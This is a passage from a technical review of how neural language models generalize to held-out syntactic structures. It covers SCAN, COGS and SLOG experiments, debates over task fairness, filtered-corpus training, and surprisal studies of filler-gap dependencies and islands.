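COGS has too few kinds of phrase to vary the number of kinds systematically, so Moisio and colleagues used SCAN, a simpler dataset that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. In SCAN, a model must translate commands into actions. For "look opposite left twice", the correct output is to turn left twice and look, and then do the same again.

Moisio and colleagues tested generalization at three levels of the grammar, with only one simple training example for each test item:

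| Level | Test item | Similar items added to the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb | "jump" | up to 90 invented verbs |
| Verb phrase | "opposite" | up to 90 invented ways of ordering a verb and a direction |
| Whole command | an invented pattern that puts three verb phrases in a new order | up to 16 other patterns of this kind |

The researchers combined different amounts of diversity at each level to make 120 training sets of nearly equal size, and trained 14 models on each. At every level, accuracy was about 0 to 3 percent with few similar items and 60 to 90 percent with many. The relation between diversity and accuracy did not differ significantly between verbs, where generalization is lexical, and the two larger units.

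This is stronger evidence that diversity matters than that lexical and structural generalization are equal. In SCAN, a single word signals each structure, so a model can learn "opposite" much as it would learn a verb with an unusual meaning. In COGS, any of three prepositions can introduce the prepositional phrase, which occurs often in training but never in the tested role. Moisio and colleagues point out both differences.

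Diversity at one level sometimes affected generalization at another. Adding 90 kinds of verb phrase raised accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 14 percent when there were 10 invented verbs, but lowered it from 93 to 76 percent when there were 90 invented verbs. The training sets were all about the same size, so more kinds of phrase meant fewer examples of each.

The SCAN results also conflict with a common measure of test difficulty. Keysers and others proposed in 2020 that models find compositional generalization harder when the combinations in the test data differ more from those in training. In SCAN, adding diversity to the training data increased this difference, because it added many combinations that the test lacked. Yet accuracy went up, with average correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. The measure doesn't distinguish between combinations that appear only in the test, which make it harder, and extra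 combinations in the training data, which can help the model.

A more specific measure does predict difficulty, at least outside language. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply sequences of functions, such as sorting a string and then removing its consonants. They varied how closely the positions and neighbors of each function in training matched those in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the match got worse, even for models that had learned to write out each intermediate result. Prepositional phrases that modify only objects in training and only subjects in the test are an extreme mismatch of this kind.

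Pruthi and colleagues also found that a new sequence of functions may not require anything new of a model, because it may be equivalent to a sequence seen in training, meaning that the two always give the same result. Models trained only on final results did well mainly on test sequences with such an equivalent. When there were no equivalents in training, their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### Relative clauses in SLOG

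When Moisio and colleagues added adjectives, participial phrases and plurals to SLOG, accuracy rose to about 35 percent on subjects with prepositional phrases, but only from zero to 1.8 percent on subjects with relative clauses.

Type diversity cannot explain this difference. Both scores come from the same training data, and both tests put a noun phrase in the role of subject, so the number of noun-phrase constructors is identical. Moisio and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Diversity may help most when the added phrases resemble the tested one. A participial phrase like "chasing a mouse" looks much like "on a mat", but none of the additions has a gap or a complete clause inside it. Relative clauses on subjects also put a second verb before the main verb, and the model has to distinguish the two.

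Even the small gain is not clearly due to diversity. Some models also scored above zero without any new kinds of noun phrase, as long as the formulas listed their terms in the original order. When Moisio and colleagues switched to another order, the score fell to zero, and adding the new phrases then raised it to 1.8 percent.

The results for center embedding make the failure more puzzling. On sentences at depth 3, such as "Emma bought the dress that the store that the girl that Max knew liked sold", the added phrases raised accuracy from near zero to around 80 percent. In these sentences, relative clauses also modify subjects, but only subjects inside other relative clauses, as in the training data. So more varied noun phrases in training can help the models process modified subjects at a new depth, but the models still fail when the modified subject is in a main clause.

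For questions across a clause boundary, such as "What did Emma say that the cat found?", adding more verb tenses also helped, especially in combination with the new noun phrases. The formulas in these experiments contain a separate tense term for each verb. When every verb is in the simple past, a model can write these terms without learning which verb each belongs to. With the extra tenses, the share of wrong answers whose only mistake was attaching a tense term to the wrong variable fell from 22.9 percent to 2.6 percent.

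On the 13 types of SLOG test that Moisio and colleagues used, average accuracy rose from 27.7 to 47.7 percent. They left out active subject questions, which are almost solved, and the three tests with nesting deeper than any in training, which require variable numbers that are missing from the training data.

### Whether the transfer is a fair test

If the original training data gives a model so little reason to put modifiers on subjects, it may be wrong to blame the model for not doing so. This objection goes back to *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019). To tell whether a failed test reveals a limitation of the model or of the data, the paper defines fairness using a very simple learner.

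This learner is given the breakdown of each sentence into parts, and the training data includes the value of every part. Like a lookup table, it stores what each operation produced from each combination of inputs. A training set is fair if this learner can use it to solve the whole task, so the set must contain every operation applied to every possible combination of inputs, though not every complete sentence.

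Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with eight logical formulas. T and F stand for true and false, ¬ reverses a truth value, ε leaves it unchanged, and ⇒ means "if … then". Half of the formulas are enough for training:

| Training | Test |
| --- | --- |
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ εT |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ εF |

To evaluate T ⇒ ¬T, the learner looks up ¬T, which it learned from F ⇒ ¬T, and gets F. It then evaluates T ⇒ F, which it learned from T ⇒ εF. This works because ⇒ depends only on the truth values of its arguments.

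A task that is fair in this sense can still be hard. Geiger and colleagues built a fair test in which networks had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Four standard networks, none of them a Transformer, scored between 47 and 54 percent, even though they were also trained on the correct answers for the parts of each sentence. Two networks designed to combine the sentences in the right order scored 80 and 90 percent. Geiger and colleagues could therefore attribute the failures to the standard architectures.

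As Moisio and colleagues interpret this standard, lexical tests are fair but structural tests are unfair. A new noun in the subject role has a formula of the same form as other plain nouns. A noun with a prepositional phrase has a formula of a different form, which the sentence-building operation has never received as a subject. "The cat that froze smiled" would be unfair for the same reason.

That verdict depends on what counts as the same input. A literal lookup table would also fail on "The cockroach ate the bat" if it had never seen "cockroach" as a subject. Lexical tests are fair only if all plain nouns count as the same input, but one could just as well count all noun phrases as the same input, as ⇒ does with formulas that have the same truth value. The definition alone can't settle whether a learner should group noun phrases this way, because that is the question the test is about.

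Wu and colleagues agreed that the COGS test is arguably unfair. Languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways, and learners presumably discover some of these differences by noticing that certain sentences never occur. A model trained on thousands of modified objects and no modified subjects could reasonably infer that subjects can't be modified. They still thought it worth testing whether models can learn a general rule that makes the right predictions.

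According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts call the difference between the lexical and structural tests fundamental in *Distinguishing Fair from Unfair Compositional Generalization Tasks* (2025), and argue that the transfer to subjects isn't a well-posed problem. Jabbar and colleagues found that a lexical test becomes harder when the tested word no longer behaves like other words of its class in the training data, and that the structural test becomes easier when the training data includes some modified subjects. They also report that pretrained models, which have seen such subjects before, have no trouble with the structural test.

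Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that this structural test is harder than the lexical ones. They also think Geiger and colleagues are unclear about whether their condition is necessary or sufficient for fairness. Geiger and colleagues formally define it as sufficient but then describe it as a minimal requirement. Moisio and colleagues accept that it is sufficient but consider it too strict to be necessary, because if it were necessary, no one could expect structural generalization from any model.

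Their own experiments are the best argument for this position. None of their training sets contains a subject modified by a prepositional phrase, so all are unfair by the strict standard, yet the Transformer reached 92.4 percent. A training set can evidently support the transfer without including the tested combination. But the original COGS data may support it too weakly for a failure to be strong evidence about the architecture.

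The evidence from pretrained models is also less clear than Jabbar and colleagues suggest. BART and T5 scored zero on the COGS test, even though they were pretrained on ordinary English, which contains many modified subjects.

Moisio and colleagues also point out that people can understand a sentence whose subject is a long, complicated phrase of a kind they have never seen. This comparison is not quite fair either, because those people have seen many other complicated subjects. A fairer comparison would be with people who had seen modifiers only on objects.

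### Adults learning an artificial language

In *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, Kim and Smolensky (2024) studied this question in adult native speakers of English. They invented a language with eight words: five nouns for shapes, a verb meaning roughly "hit", a verb meaning "hop", and one adjective. Unlike in English, the verb comes first and the adjective follows its noun.

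Participants watched short videos of moving shapes and typed a description of each, with a list of the words on the screen. During training, they saw the correct answer after every mistake and had to type it before going on. With English words in place of the invented ones, the sentences looked like this:

| | Sentence | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | hit star square-blue | The star hits the blue square. |
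| Training | hit circle star | The circle hits the star. |
| New structure | hit star-blue square | The blue star hits the square. |
| New structure | hit star-blue square-blue | The blue star hits the blue square. |

The 20 training examples used the adjective only on objects. The test had 14 videos and no feedback. Five repeated training examples, five called for new sentences with familiar structures, and four called for an adjective on the subject. Kim and Smolensky analyzed only the participants who showed they had learned the language by getting all five repeated examples right.

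In the first experiment, 26 of 68 participants met this condition. They gave the expected answer in 98 percent of the new sentences with familiar structures and in 88 percent of those with a modified subject. Twenty-two of the 26 put the adjective on the subject every time.

Participants might have been following English, where "the blue star" can be a subject. So in the second experiment, the adjective meant that a shape had cracked as a result of the collision. English can express such a result for an object, as in "The man wiped the table clean", but not for a subject. "The man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted the man. If participants relied on this restriction, they should have kept the adjective on the object.

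Of 112 participants, 55 learned the language this time. They produced the expected modified subjects 68 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for familiar structures. The rate for modified subjects differed significantly between two versions of the experiment that assigned different meanings to the invented words, but was above 50 percent in both. About 47 percent of the learners always used the adjective on subjects, and another 38 percent did so at least once. Only seven people, or 13 percent, never did, as if the adjective could modify only objects.

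Kim and Smolensky conclude that COGS is a fair test of whether models generalize as people do. The training data fits more than one rule, but they don't consider this a flaw because the test is meant to show which rule a learner prefers. Geiger and colleagues asked a different question. A model that allows modifiers only on objects doesn't generalize as people do, but this doesn't show that its architecture can't learn the general rule.

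A preference for general rules is also useful in practice, because no learner encounters modifiers in every position. Kim and Linzen found a few modified subjects in speech to children, but they think children probably never hear a prepositional phrase on some kinds of subject, such as the subject of a clause inside two others. Children would need structural generalization to understand those sentences, whether or not they had heard modifiers on simpler subjects.

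The experiments have limits as evidence about COGS and SLOG. They used adjectives, which are simpler than prepositional phrases and much simpler than relative clauses. In the English–Japanese translation experiment, a Transformer did far better when adjectives moved to the subject than when prepositional phrases or relative clauses did. Kim and Smolensky tried prepositional phrases in pilot studies, but only about 10 percent of participants learned the language. The experiments also asked people to produce sentences, whereas the models had to interpret them.

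The influence of the participants' English is harder to rule out. The second experiment prevents them from transferring one construction directly, but the participants already knew that subjects and objects can generally contain the same kinds of phrase. A model trained from scratch has to learn this from COGS alone. The results therefore don't show what a person without a first language would do with the same evidence, and they can't show that the human preference is innate.

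## Language models whose training text lacks subject relative clauses

In SLOG, LLaMA's fine-tuning data lacked relative clauses on subjects, but its pretraining text did not, so its partial success with them is not a held-out result. A true held-out test of a pretrained model requires pretraining text that also lacks the construction.

### How much exposure to words raises scores

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare the problem to an experiment in which a researcher shows a child a made-up creature called a wug, then two of them. A child who says "wugs" must have a rule for plurals. Saying "slugs" would not show this, because the child could have remembered the word.

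The lexical tests in COGS use real words such as "hedgehog", which T5's pretraining text almost certainly contains in every role. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced these words in two ways. In one version they used strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in the pretraining text. In the other they added new symbols to T5's vocabulary, each with a new vector. They also tested the replacements in familiar roles, to see how hard unfamiliar words are in themselves. These are T5's scores, in percent:

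| Words in the tested positions | New roles | Familiar roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real words | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Made-up strings (four kinds) | 74.0–79.8 | 69.9–78.3 |
| New symbols, random starting vectors | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New symbols, average of existing vectors | 7.0 | 37.9 |

Over all 21 types in COGS, T5's score fell from 83 percent to between 64 and 69 percent with the strings, and to 32 percent at best with the symbols. Kim and colleagues conclude that exposure had inflated the earlier scores by 14 to 19 points as measured with the strings, and by about 51 points as measured with the symbols.

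Neither figure isolates the effect of earlier exposure to a word in the withheld role. With the strings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones, so the loss seems to come from the strange words themselves, whatever their role. The symbols do cause a large extra loss in new roles, but they also lower the scores of pretrained models in some other way. A small T5 with random starting weights scored 87 percent on the lexical types with these symbols, while the fully pretrained version scored 33 percent. Lack of exposure can't explain that gap, since the model with random weights had no pretraining at all. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) similarly reports that replacing words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models trained from scratch.

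Kim and colleagues argue that withholding a pattern only from the fine-tuning data tests whether a model can adapt to a task when its examples are incomplete. This is their reply to a possible objection that such withholding is enough because writing formulas is a new task for T5. The original test measures whether understanding "X saw Y" is enough to understand "Y saw X", so any earlier evidence about the second sentence invalidates the test.

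Swapping words does not control for exposure to structures. Kim and colleagues point out that this would require finding and removing every instance of a structure from the pretraining text and training the model again, which they left to future work. They doubted that exposure had helped much in their tests. With real words, four sizes of T5 scored between 0 and 5.3 percent on the three structural types of COGS combined. A pretrained model's failure on such a test is therefore more informative than its success, because the model failed despite the exposure.

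### Removing a construction from ordinary text

Direct evidence for a construction consists of sentences that contain it, while indirect evidence consists of other sentences from which a learner could infer that the construction is grammatical. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) takes this distinction from research on language acquisition. If a model learns a construction without direct evidence, it must have generalized from indirect evidence.

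In *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil (2024) removed one construction at a time from a sample of 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia, then trained LSTMs and Transformers of similar size on the rest. Patil calls this method filtered corpus training. The Transformers had eight layers and about 67 million parameters. For most constructions, an automatic parser marked which words in each sentence depend on which, and a filter removed every sentence with a certain pattern of dependencies.

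Three of the 15 filters concern modified subjects. The shares in this table come from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, who rebuilt the filters:

| The filter removes sentences with | Share of the text | Test sentence | Wrong version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a relative clause on the subject, or on a noun that modifies the subject | 2.82% | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer. | suffers |
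| a prepositional phrase between the subject and its predicate | 18.30% | A sketch of lights doesn't appear. | don't |
| a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject containing a relative clause | 0.01% | A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves. | herself |

The first filter removes the structure regardless of which words it contains, so the model is tested on structural generalization. Some of the other filters, such as the one for passives, remove a construction only when it contains words from the test, so the model is tested on lexical generalization.

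These filters are imperfect because the parser makes mistakes. Patil preferred filters that remove too much, but Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many sentences the filter missed. Manual checks in *Under the Influence* (2026) showed that a filter for reflexive pronouns missed many sentences when it searched for their dictionary forms, so the researchers searched for the written words instead. Searching for words would not work for relative clauses, because "that" and "who" have other uses and English often leaves them out, as in "the dog Max held".

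### One minimal pair

The test sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. Each pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. Each sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to its words, and the model passes if the grammatical sentence scores higher.

"Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" and "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffers" are identical up to the last word, so the shared words cancel out. Apart from a small difference in how likely the sentence is to end there, the margin between the two scores is:

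m = log P(suffer | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie) − log P(suffers | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie)

If a model gave "suffer" a probability of 0.0006 and "suffers" 0.0002, m would be log 3, or about 1.1, and the model would pass. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail, because "Natalie" is singular. But a model could also pass by matching the verb to the first noun of the sentence, or by repeating the number of the earlier verb, "aren't", which is also plural.

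Choosing between these sentences is much easier than writing a logical form. Guessing is right half the time, and the model only has to identify the subject as plural. A logical form would have to state who suffers and who isn't disturbing whom, which means connecting "boys" to the gap before "aren't". Every term would also have to be right, in a notation the model has just learned. Much of T5's difficulty on SLOG came from the notation alone, and minimal pairs don't require it.

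### What happens when the sentences are gone

According to Dai and colleagues, removing all direct evidence for a construction generally had only modest effects in Patil's experiments. Most of what the models learned about these constructions therefore did not depend on seeing them, and Dai and colleagues tried to find out which other sentences it depended on.

They trained five Transformers of Patil's design on the full text and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a result. If f is a measure of the model's errors on the minimal pairs, the estimated effect of leaving out sentence i is:

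f(without i) − f(with i) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ is the gradient of the model's loss on sentence i, and q is the gradient of f. Each gradient gives the direction in which a change to the weights would increase that quantity fastest. H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A large positive value means that errors would increase without the sentence. Dai and colleagues computed an approximation, scaled so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not match the filter, which they call the indirect evidence, and trained the models again. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or 60,000 sentences of direct evidence. These are the average scores in percent on minimal pairs that they had not used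 to select the sentences:

| Test | Full text | Random sentences removed | Direct evidence removed | Indirect evidence removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Reflexive after a subject with a relative clause | 59.1 | 62.1 | (too few sentences) | 33.6 |

The 69.1 percent is close to a held-out result, but the models still saw almost 9,000 sentences with a relative clause on the subject, because the 60,000 removed were 87 percent of the total. Patil removed all such sentences, and Dai and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results. The loss of 4.5 points is also only slightly larger than the variation between runs. For prepositional phrases, the removal covered only 13 percent of the direct evidence, so very little can be concluded from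 the unchanged score.

Removing indirect evidence hurt performance more than removing direct evidence in both tests of agreement. Direct evidence still matters. Of the 100 sentences with the most influence on agreement across relative clauses, an average of 66 had a relative clause on the subject, although such sentences make up less than 3 percent of the text. But there are few of them, and they account for only 15 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences.

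Accuracy on the reflexive test can depend heavily on other constructions. Only a few hundred sentences in the text match the test's filter. Without the indirect evidence, accuracy fell well below 50 percent, so the models mostly preferred "herself" in the sentence about the actresses and Alice, as a nearest-noun rule would. One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Its reflexive also has to agree with a subject that contains a second noun, but the modifier is a prepositional phrase rather than a relative clause. One would expect this kind of transfer from a model that treats modified subjects alike.

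For agreement across relative clauses, it is less clear what the useful sentences have in common. Dai and colleagues measured how many of a filter's conditions each sentence meets, but this filter has only one structural condition, so every sentence that the filter doesn't catch scores zero. They also selected sentences using minimal pairs built from the same templates as the final test. Where the models had not learned a construction well, as with the reflexives, removing sentences may partly have disturbed the models' preferences about those templates.

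### A rare construction learned from common ones

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, hypothesized that specific kinds of sentences help models learn phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their training text had 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person is exposed to, and contained 2,448 of these phrases. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase higher than four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

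Transformers trained on the full text passed 70 percent of the items, and those trained without the phrases passed 47 percent. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20 percent of the time. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25 percent, but that treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses, when they all involve the same correct phrase. The 47 percent score is well above both figures. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero.

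The search for phrases to remove from the training text may have missed a few. To see whether a few hundred examples could matter, Misra and Mahowald put 300 of the 2,448 phrases into an ungrammatical order, like "five beautiful a days", and left the rest as they were. The scores on both orders barely changed. When all the phrases were in the ungrammatical order, models scored 37 percent on that order, lower than the roughly 43 percent they scored on the real order without ever seeing it. Something else in English evidently helps models learn the order of "a beautiful five days" in particular.

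Misra and Mahowald then removed the phrases along with other text that might help a model learn them. Two of these removals made the unseen phrases much less probable. One took out expressions that treat a plural amount as a single unit, such as "a few days" and "Five miles is a long way to go". The other made numerals as common as adjectives after "a" and "an", where adjectives are normally about 15 times as frequent. Removing a large random part of the text lowered the probability less. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, even though they look most like the tested phrases.

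The phrases also helped more when they contained a wide range of adjectives and nouns, which is consistent with the benefits of type diversity on COGS. Ordinary text provides even more related evidence for relative clauses on subjects, because it contains many subjects with other modifiers and many relative clauses on other nouns. The COGS and SLOG training sets lack most of this evidence, which may explain much of the difference between the near-zero scores there and the modest losses here, although the easier test must also explain some of it.

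All these studies test whether a model recognizes the form of a sentence, which it can do without understanding the sentence. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested both form and meaning with sentences like "He can't walk, let alone run", where the second activity must be more demanding than the first. Models trained on a human-scale corpus were sensitive to the grammatical restrictions on "let alone" but not to this part of its meaning. Success on "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify who suffers. SLOG tests whether models can interpret a relative clause that modifies a subject, but none of the filtered-corpus studies described here do.

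### Current frontier models

No published study seems to have tested late-2026 frontier models on COGS or SLOG by prompting them. Jabbar and colleagues write that "no present-day models get any traction" on their hard COGS task, but Moisio and colleagues report that the same study found that pretrained models succeed on modified subjects. If so, the quoted claim can't apply to every current model. In the closest result for a recent large model, GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent when Yang and colleagues tested it on questions, but it was again choosing between two sentences.

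In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) did require a model to produce new combinations. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 to apply pairs of grammatical changes, such as making a sentence passive and then turning it into a question. At test, the model had to combine changes that it had been trained on only in other pairs. It did poorly, but did better when given the result of the first change. When training omitted the intermediate results, the model rarely produced an exact answer even for familiar pairs. Because the dataset was small and the model was far less capable than current frontier models, these results give little basis for predicting how the best models would do on SLOG.

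One could easily prompt a frontier model with several hundred SLOG training examples, in which relative clauses modify objects but never main-clause subjects, and then ask it for the formula of "The cat that froze smiled". The model would probably do well, but this would not show that it can generalize to a held-out construction, because its training text contains the construction in English. That text probably also includes the datasets, which have been public for years, and papers that print test sentences beside their formulas. The model could also work through the grammar in writing before it answered.

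Such a test could still show whether a model can extend a notation to a structure missing from the examples. The notation would have to be new, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training, and a second prompt would have to include a few examples with modified subjects. If accuracy was equally high with both prompts, the missing examples made no difference. If it was high only with the second, the model needed to see the combination in the new notation despite knowing it in English. Low accuracy with both would suggest that the model had trouble with the notation.

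An invented language like the one Kim and Smolensky taught to adults would allow a more direct comparison with people, because the model and the participants would already know English and could learn from the same examples.

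## Whether language models expect a gap after a filler

SLOG requires a model to write down which phrase fills a gap. A simpler test works for language models that only predict the next word. After "I know what the lion devoured", the sentence needs a gap, because "what" is already the object. In "I know that the lion devoured", the verb still needs an object, such as "a gazelle". A model that connects fillers with gaps should predict different next words in the two cases.

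### Four versions of a sentence

Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, measured these predictions with surprisal:

S(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

The unit is the bit, and each additional bit means that the word is half as probable. They wrote every test sentence in four versions, with and without a filler and with and without a gap. The surprisals in this table are invented to show the calculation, and each is the total for the words after "devoured":

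| | Filler | Gap | Sentence | Invented surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | no | no | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | 22 bits |
| b | yes | no | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | 25 bits |
| c | no | yes | I know that the lion devoured __ at sunrise. | 14 bits |
| d | yes | yes | I know what the lion devoured __ at sunrise. | 9 bits |

Versions b and c are ungrammatical. The licensing interaction is a difference of two differences:

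(S(b) − S(a)) − (S(d) − S(c)) = (25 − 22) − (9 − 14) = 3 + 5 = 8 bits

The filler makes the object 3 bits more surprising. It makes the gap 5 bits less surprising, which means "at sunrise" is 32 times as probable right after the verb when the sentence has "what". A model that ignores the filler scores zero. Comparing total surprisal would be misleading, because version a has a higher total than version c just from having two more words. Each subtraction compares the same words after the verb, so sentence length cancels out.

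Wilcox and colleagues measured surprisal both just after the gap position and over the whole rest of the clause. The longer stretch matters for version b because the sentence could still become grammatical, as in "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle with", so the surprise may be spread over several words.

### What the early recurrent models had learned

They tested two LSTMs that other researchers had trained, one on 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia and a larger one on about ten times as much text. Both showed a clear licensing interaction for gaps in subject, object and indirect-object position, including sentences like "I know who the businessman showed the presentation to __ yesterday". A model that counts five-word sequences scored exactly zero. The models in the SLOG experiments mostly failed on indirect-object gaps in relative clauses, but they had to output the filler's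 role, and their SLOG training data contained no such gaps. The LSTMs only had to expect a gap, and ordinary text contains the construction they were tested on.

To increase the distance between filler and gap, Wilcox and colleagues lengthened the subject by up to 12 words, in sentences like "I know what your new friend from France who arrived last week gave __ to Sam". The added length had no significant effect on the larger model and only a tiny effect on some measurements of the smaller one. The subject in this example contains a relative clause with its own gap, so the models can keep expecting a gap for "what" while they process another filler-gap dependency. Both models also mostly expected only one gap per filler. The interaction was much smaller when the sentence had two gaps, as in "I know what __ devoured __ at sunrise".

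An island is a structure in which a gap cannot belong to a filler outside it. The linguist John Ross introduced the term in 1967. Wilcox and colleagues counted an island as learned if the licensing interaction was significantly smaller inside it than in a comparable position where a gap is allowed, even if the interaction did not fall to zero.

| Island | Ungrammatical example | Larger LSTM | Smaller LSTM |
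| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause with "whether" | I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured __ at the party. | learned | partly learned |
| Adverbial clause | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian misplaced __. | learned | learned |
| Relative clause | I know who the family bought the painting that depicted __ last year. | learned in 3 of 4 comparisons | learned in all 4 |
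| Prepositional phrase on the subject | I know who the painting by __ fetched a high price at auction. | not learned | not learned |

Both models failed on the last island. English allows a gap in a prepositional phrase that modifies an object, as in "I know who the family bought the painting by __ last year", but not in one that modifies a subject. The larger model expected gaps in both positions, and the smaller model treated both as islands. The larger model's one failure with relative clauses was also on a subject, "the painting that depicted __".

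### Why later studies separate the two halves

A licensing interaction of 8 bits could also come from differences of 0 and 8 bits instead of 3 and 5. The model would then assign higher surprisal to a gap without a filler, but a filler would not make it expect a gap. Later studies therefore report the two differences separately. The filled-gap effect, S(b) − S(a), should be positive, and the unlicensed-gap effect, S(d) − S(c), should be negative.

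Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues (2025), in *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models*, point out that filled-gap effects and unlicensed-gap effects are not equally informative. In "My brother wanted to know who Ruth will bring us home to __ at Christmas", "us" fills the object position after "bring", and the gap comes later. A model may therefore assign "us" low surprisal because a later gap is still possible. This makes the lack of a filled-gap effect weak evidence that a model can't link the filler to that position, whereas the lack of an unlicensed-gap effect is strong evidence.

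The two effects can differ in size within the same model. Norwegian, unlike English, allows a gap at the beginning of a clause like "when __ is scheduled". In a Norwegian LSTM, the unlicensed-gap effect was about as large in these clauses as in ordinary ones with the Norwegian word for "that", but the filled-gap effect was near zero. The combined score would have made the model look only partly successful.

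Kobzeva and colleagues trained LSTMs and small GPT-2-style Transformers on 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia and 113 million of Norwegian. Norwegian, unlike English, allows gaps in "whether" clauses. The Norwegian models expected gaps in "whether" clauses at least as much as in "that" clauses, while the English models expected them less. Together, these results are better evidence than the English results alone that the models learn islands from the language. If the English models had trouble only because the sentences are complicated, the Norwegian models should have had the same trouble with the Norwegian translations.

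The English models got some of these clauses wrong. In the ungrammatical "He found out what they confirmed when __ is scheduled", they showed an unlicensed-gap effect similar to the one in grammatical "that" clauses.

Kobzeva and colleagues also put up to four more clauses between the filler and the gap, as in "He knows what she thought the parents found out the student used __ on the exam". Without the word "that", the effects mostly held up through several clauses, though they faded faster in the Transformers. When each clause began with "that", the effects shrank significantly with almost every added clause, starting with the first. People seem not to mind the extra word, at least with two levels of embedding. One short word per clause adds little distance, so the marked clause boundary itself seems to cause the models' difficulty. This may be relevant to SLOG, where questions such as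 "What did Emma say that the cat found?" are among the hardest.

All the models expected gaps in prepositional phrases inside subjects much less than in allowed positions, although half of the individual effects were still distinguishable from zero. These results look better than those from 2018, but the allowed positions were whole subjects, as in "She discovered what __ will confirm the suspicion", rather than prepositional phrases on objects. The English LSTM is the smaller model from 2018, which treated prepositional phrases as islands everywhere, so the new comparison can't show that it has learned anything specific to subjects.

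### Parasitic gaps and the poverty of the stimulus

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) later concluded in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* that neural models learn that fillers are linked to gaps, that the link can be any length, and which islands constrain it. They took this as evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for this construction. If a network without innate grammar can learn these facts from text, children may not need innate grammar to learn them either.

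Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, object that the tests left out the cases that linguists find most telling. Sometimes a second gap makes a forbidden gap acceptable:

```
Parasitic gap
  Wrong:  I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon.
  Right:  I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon.
```

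Across-the-board movement
  Wrong:  I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy you soon.
  Right:  I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon.
```

Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement, and tested seven models. For each set, they computed how much a model prefers the gap:

Δ = S(word that fills the gap) − S(word after an empty gap)

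In the examples, these words are "you" and "soon". The direct test requires Δ to be positive when the sentence has a filler. GPT-3 passed it on 40.9 percent of the parasitic gaps and 71.6 percent of the across-the-board sentences. No other model exceeded 18.1 percent on parasitic gaps or 30.1 percent on across-the-board sentences.

The direct test can be unfair to a model because "you" is a very common word. The other test therefore requires only that Δ be larger with a filler than without one, as in "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon". This is equivalent to requiring a positive licensing interaction, which rearranges the same four surprisals. Only GPT-3 and GPT-j, an open model trained on 402 billion tokens, performed convincingly. GPT-2 stayed below 80 percent. By a common estimate of how much speech children hear, GPT-2's training data amounts to 730 years of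 experience and GPT-3's to about 10,000.

Lan and colleagues then asked whether the failures came from the models or from their training text. They trained a Transformer on English Wikipedia, equivalent to about eight years of linguistic experience, and then trained it again with 200 added sentences that were simpler than the test sentences (for example, "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today").

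| Percent passed | Parasitic gaps | Across the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct test, original text | 1.3 | 13.7 |
| Direct test, with added sentences | 5.3 | 35.8 |
| Comparison with no filler, original text | 14.4 | 56.7 |
| Comparison with no filler, with added sentences | 65.5 | 97.2 |

They infer, tentatively, that ordinary text contains too little evidence for a learner without linguistic biases, and that people must therefore have such biases.

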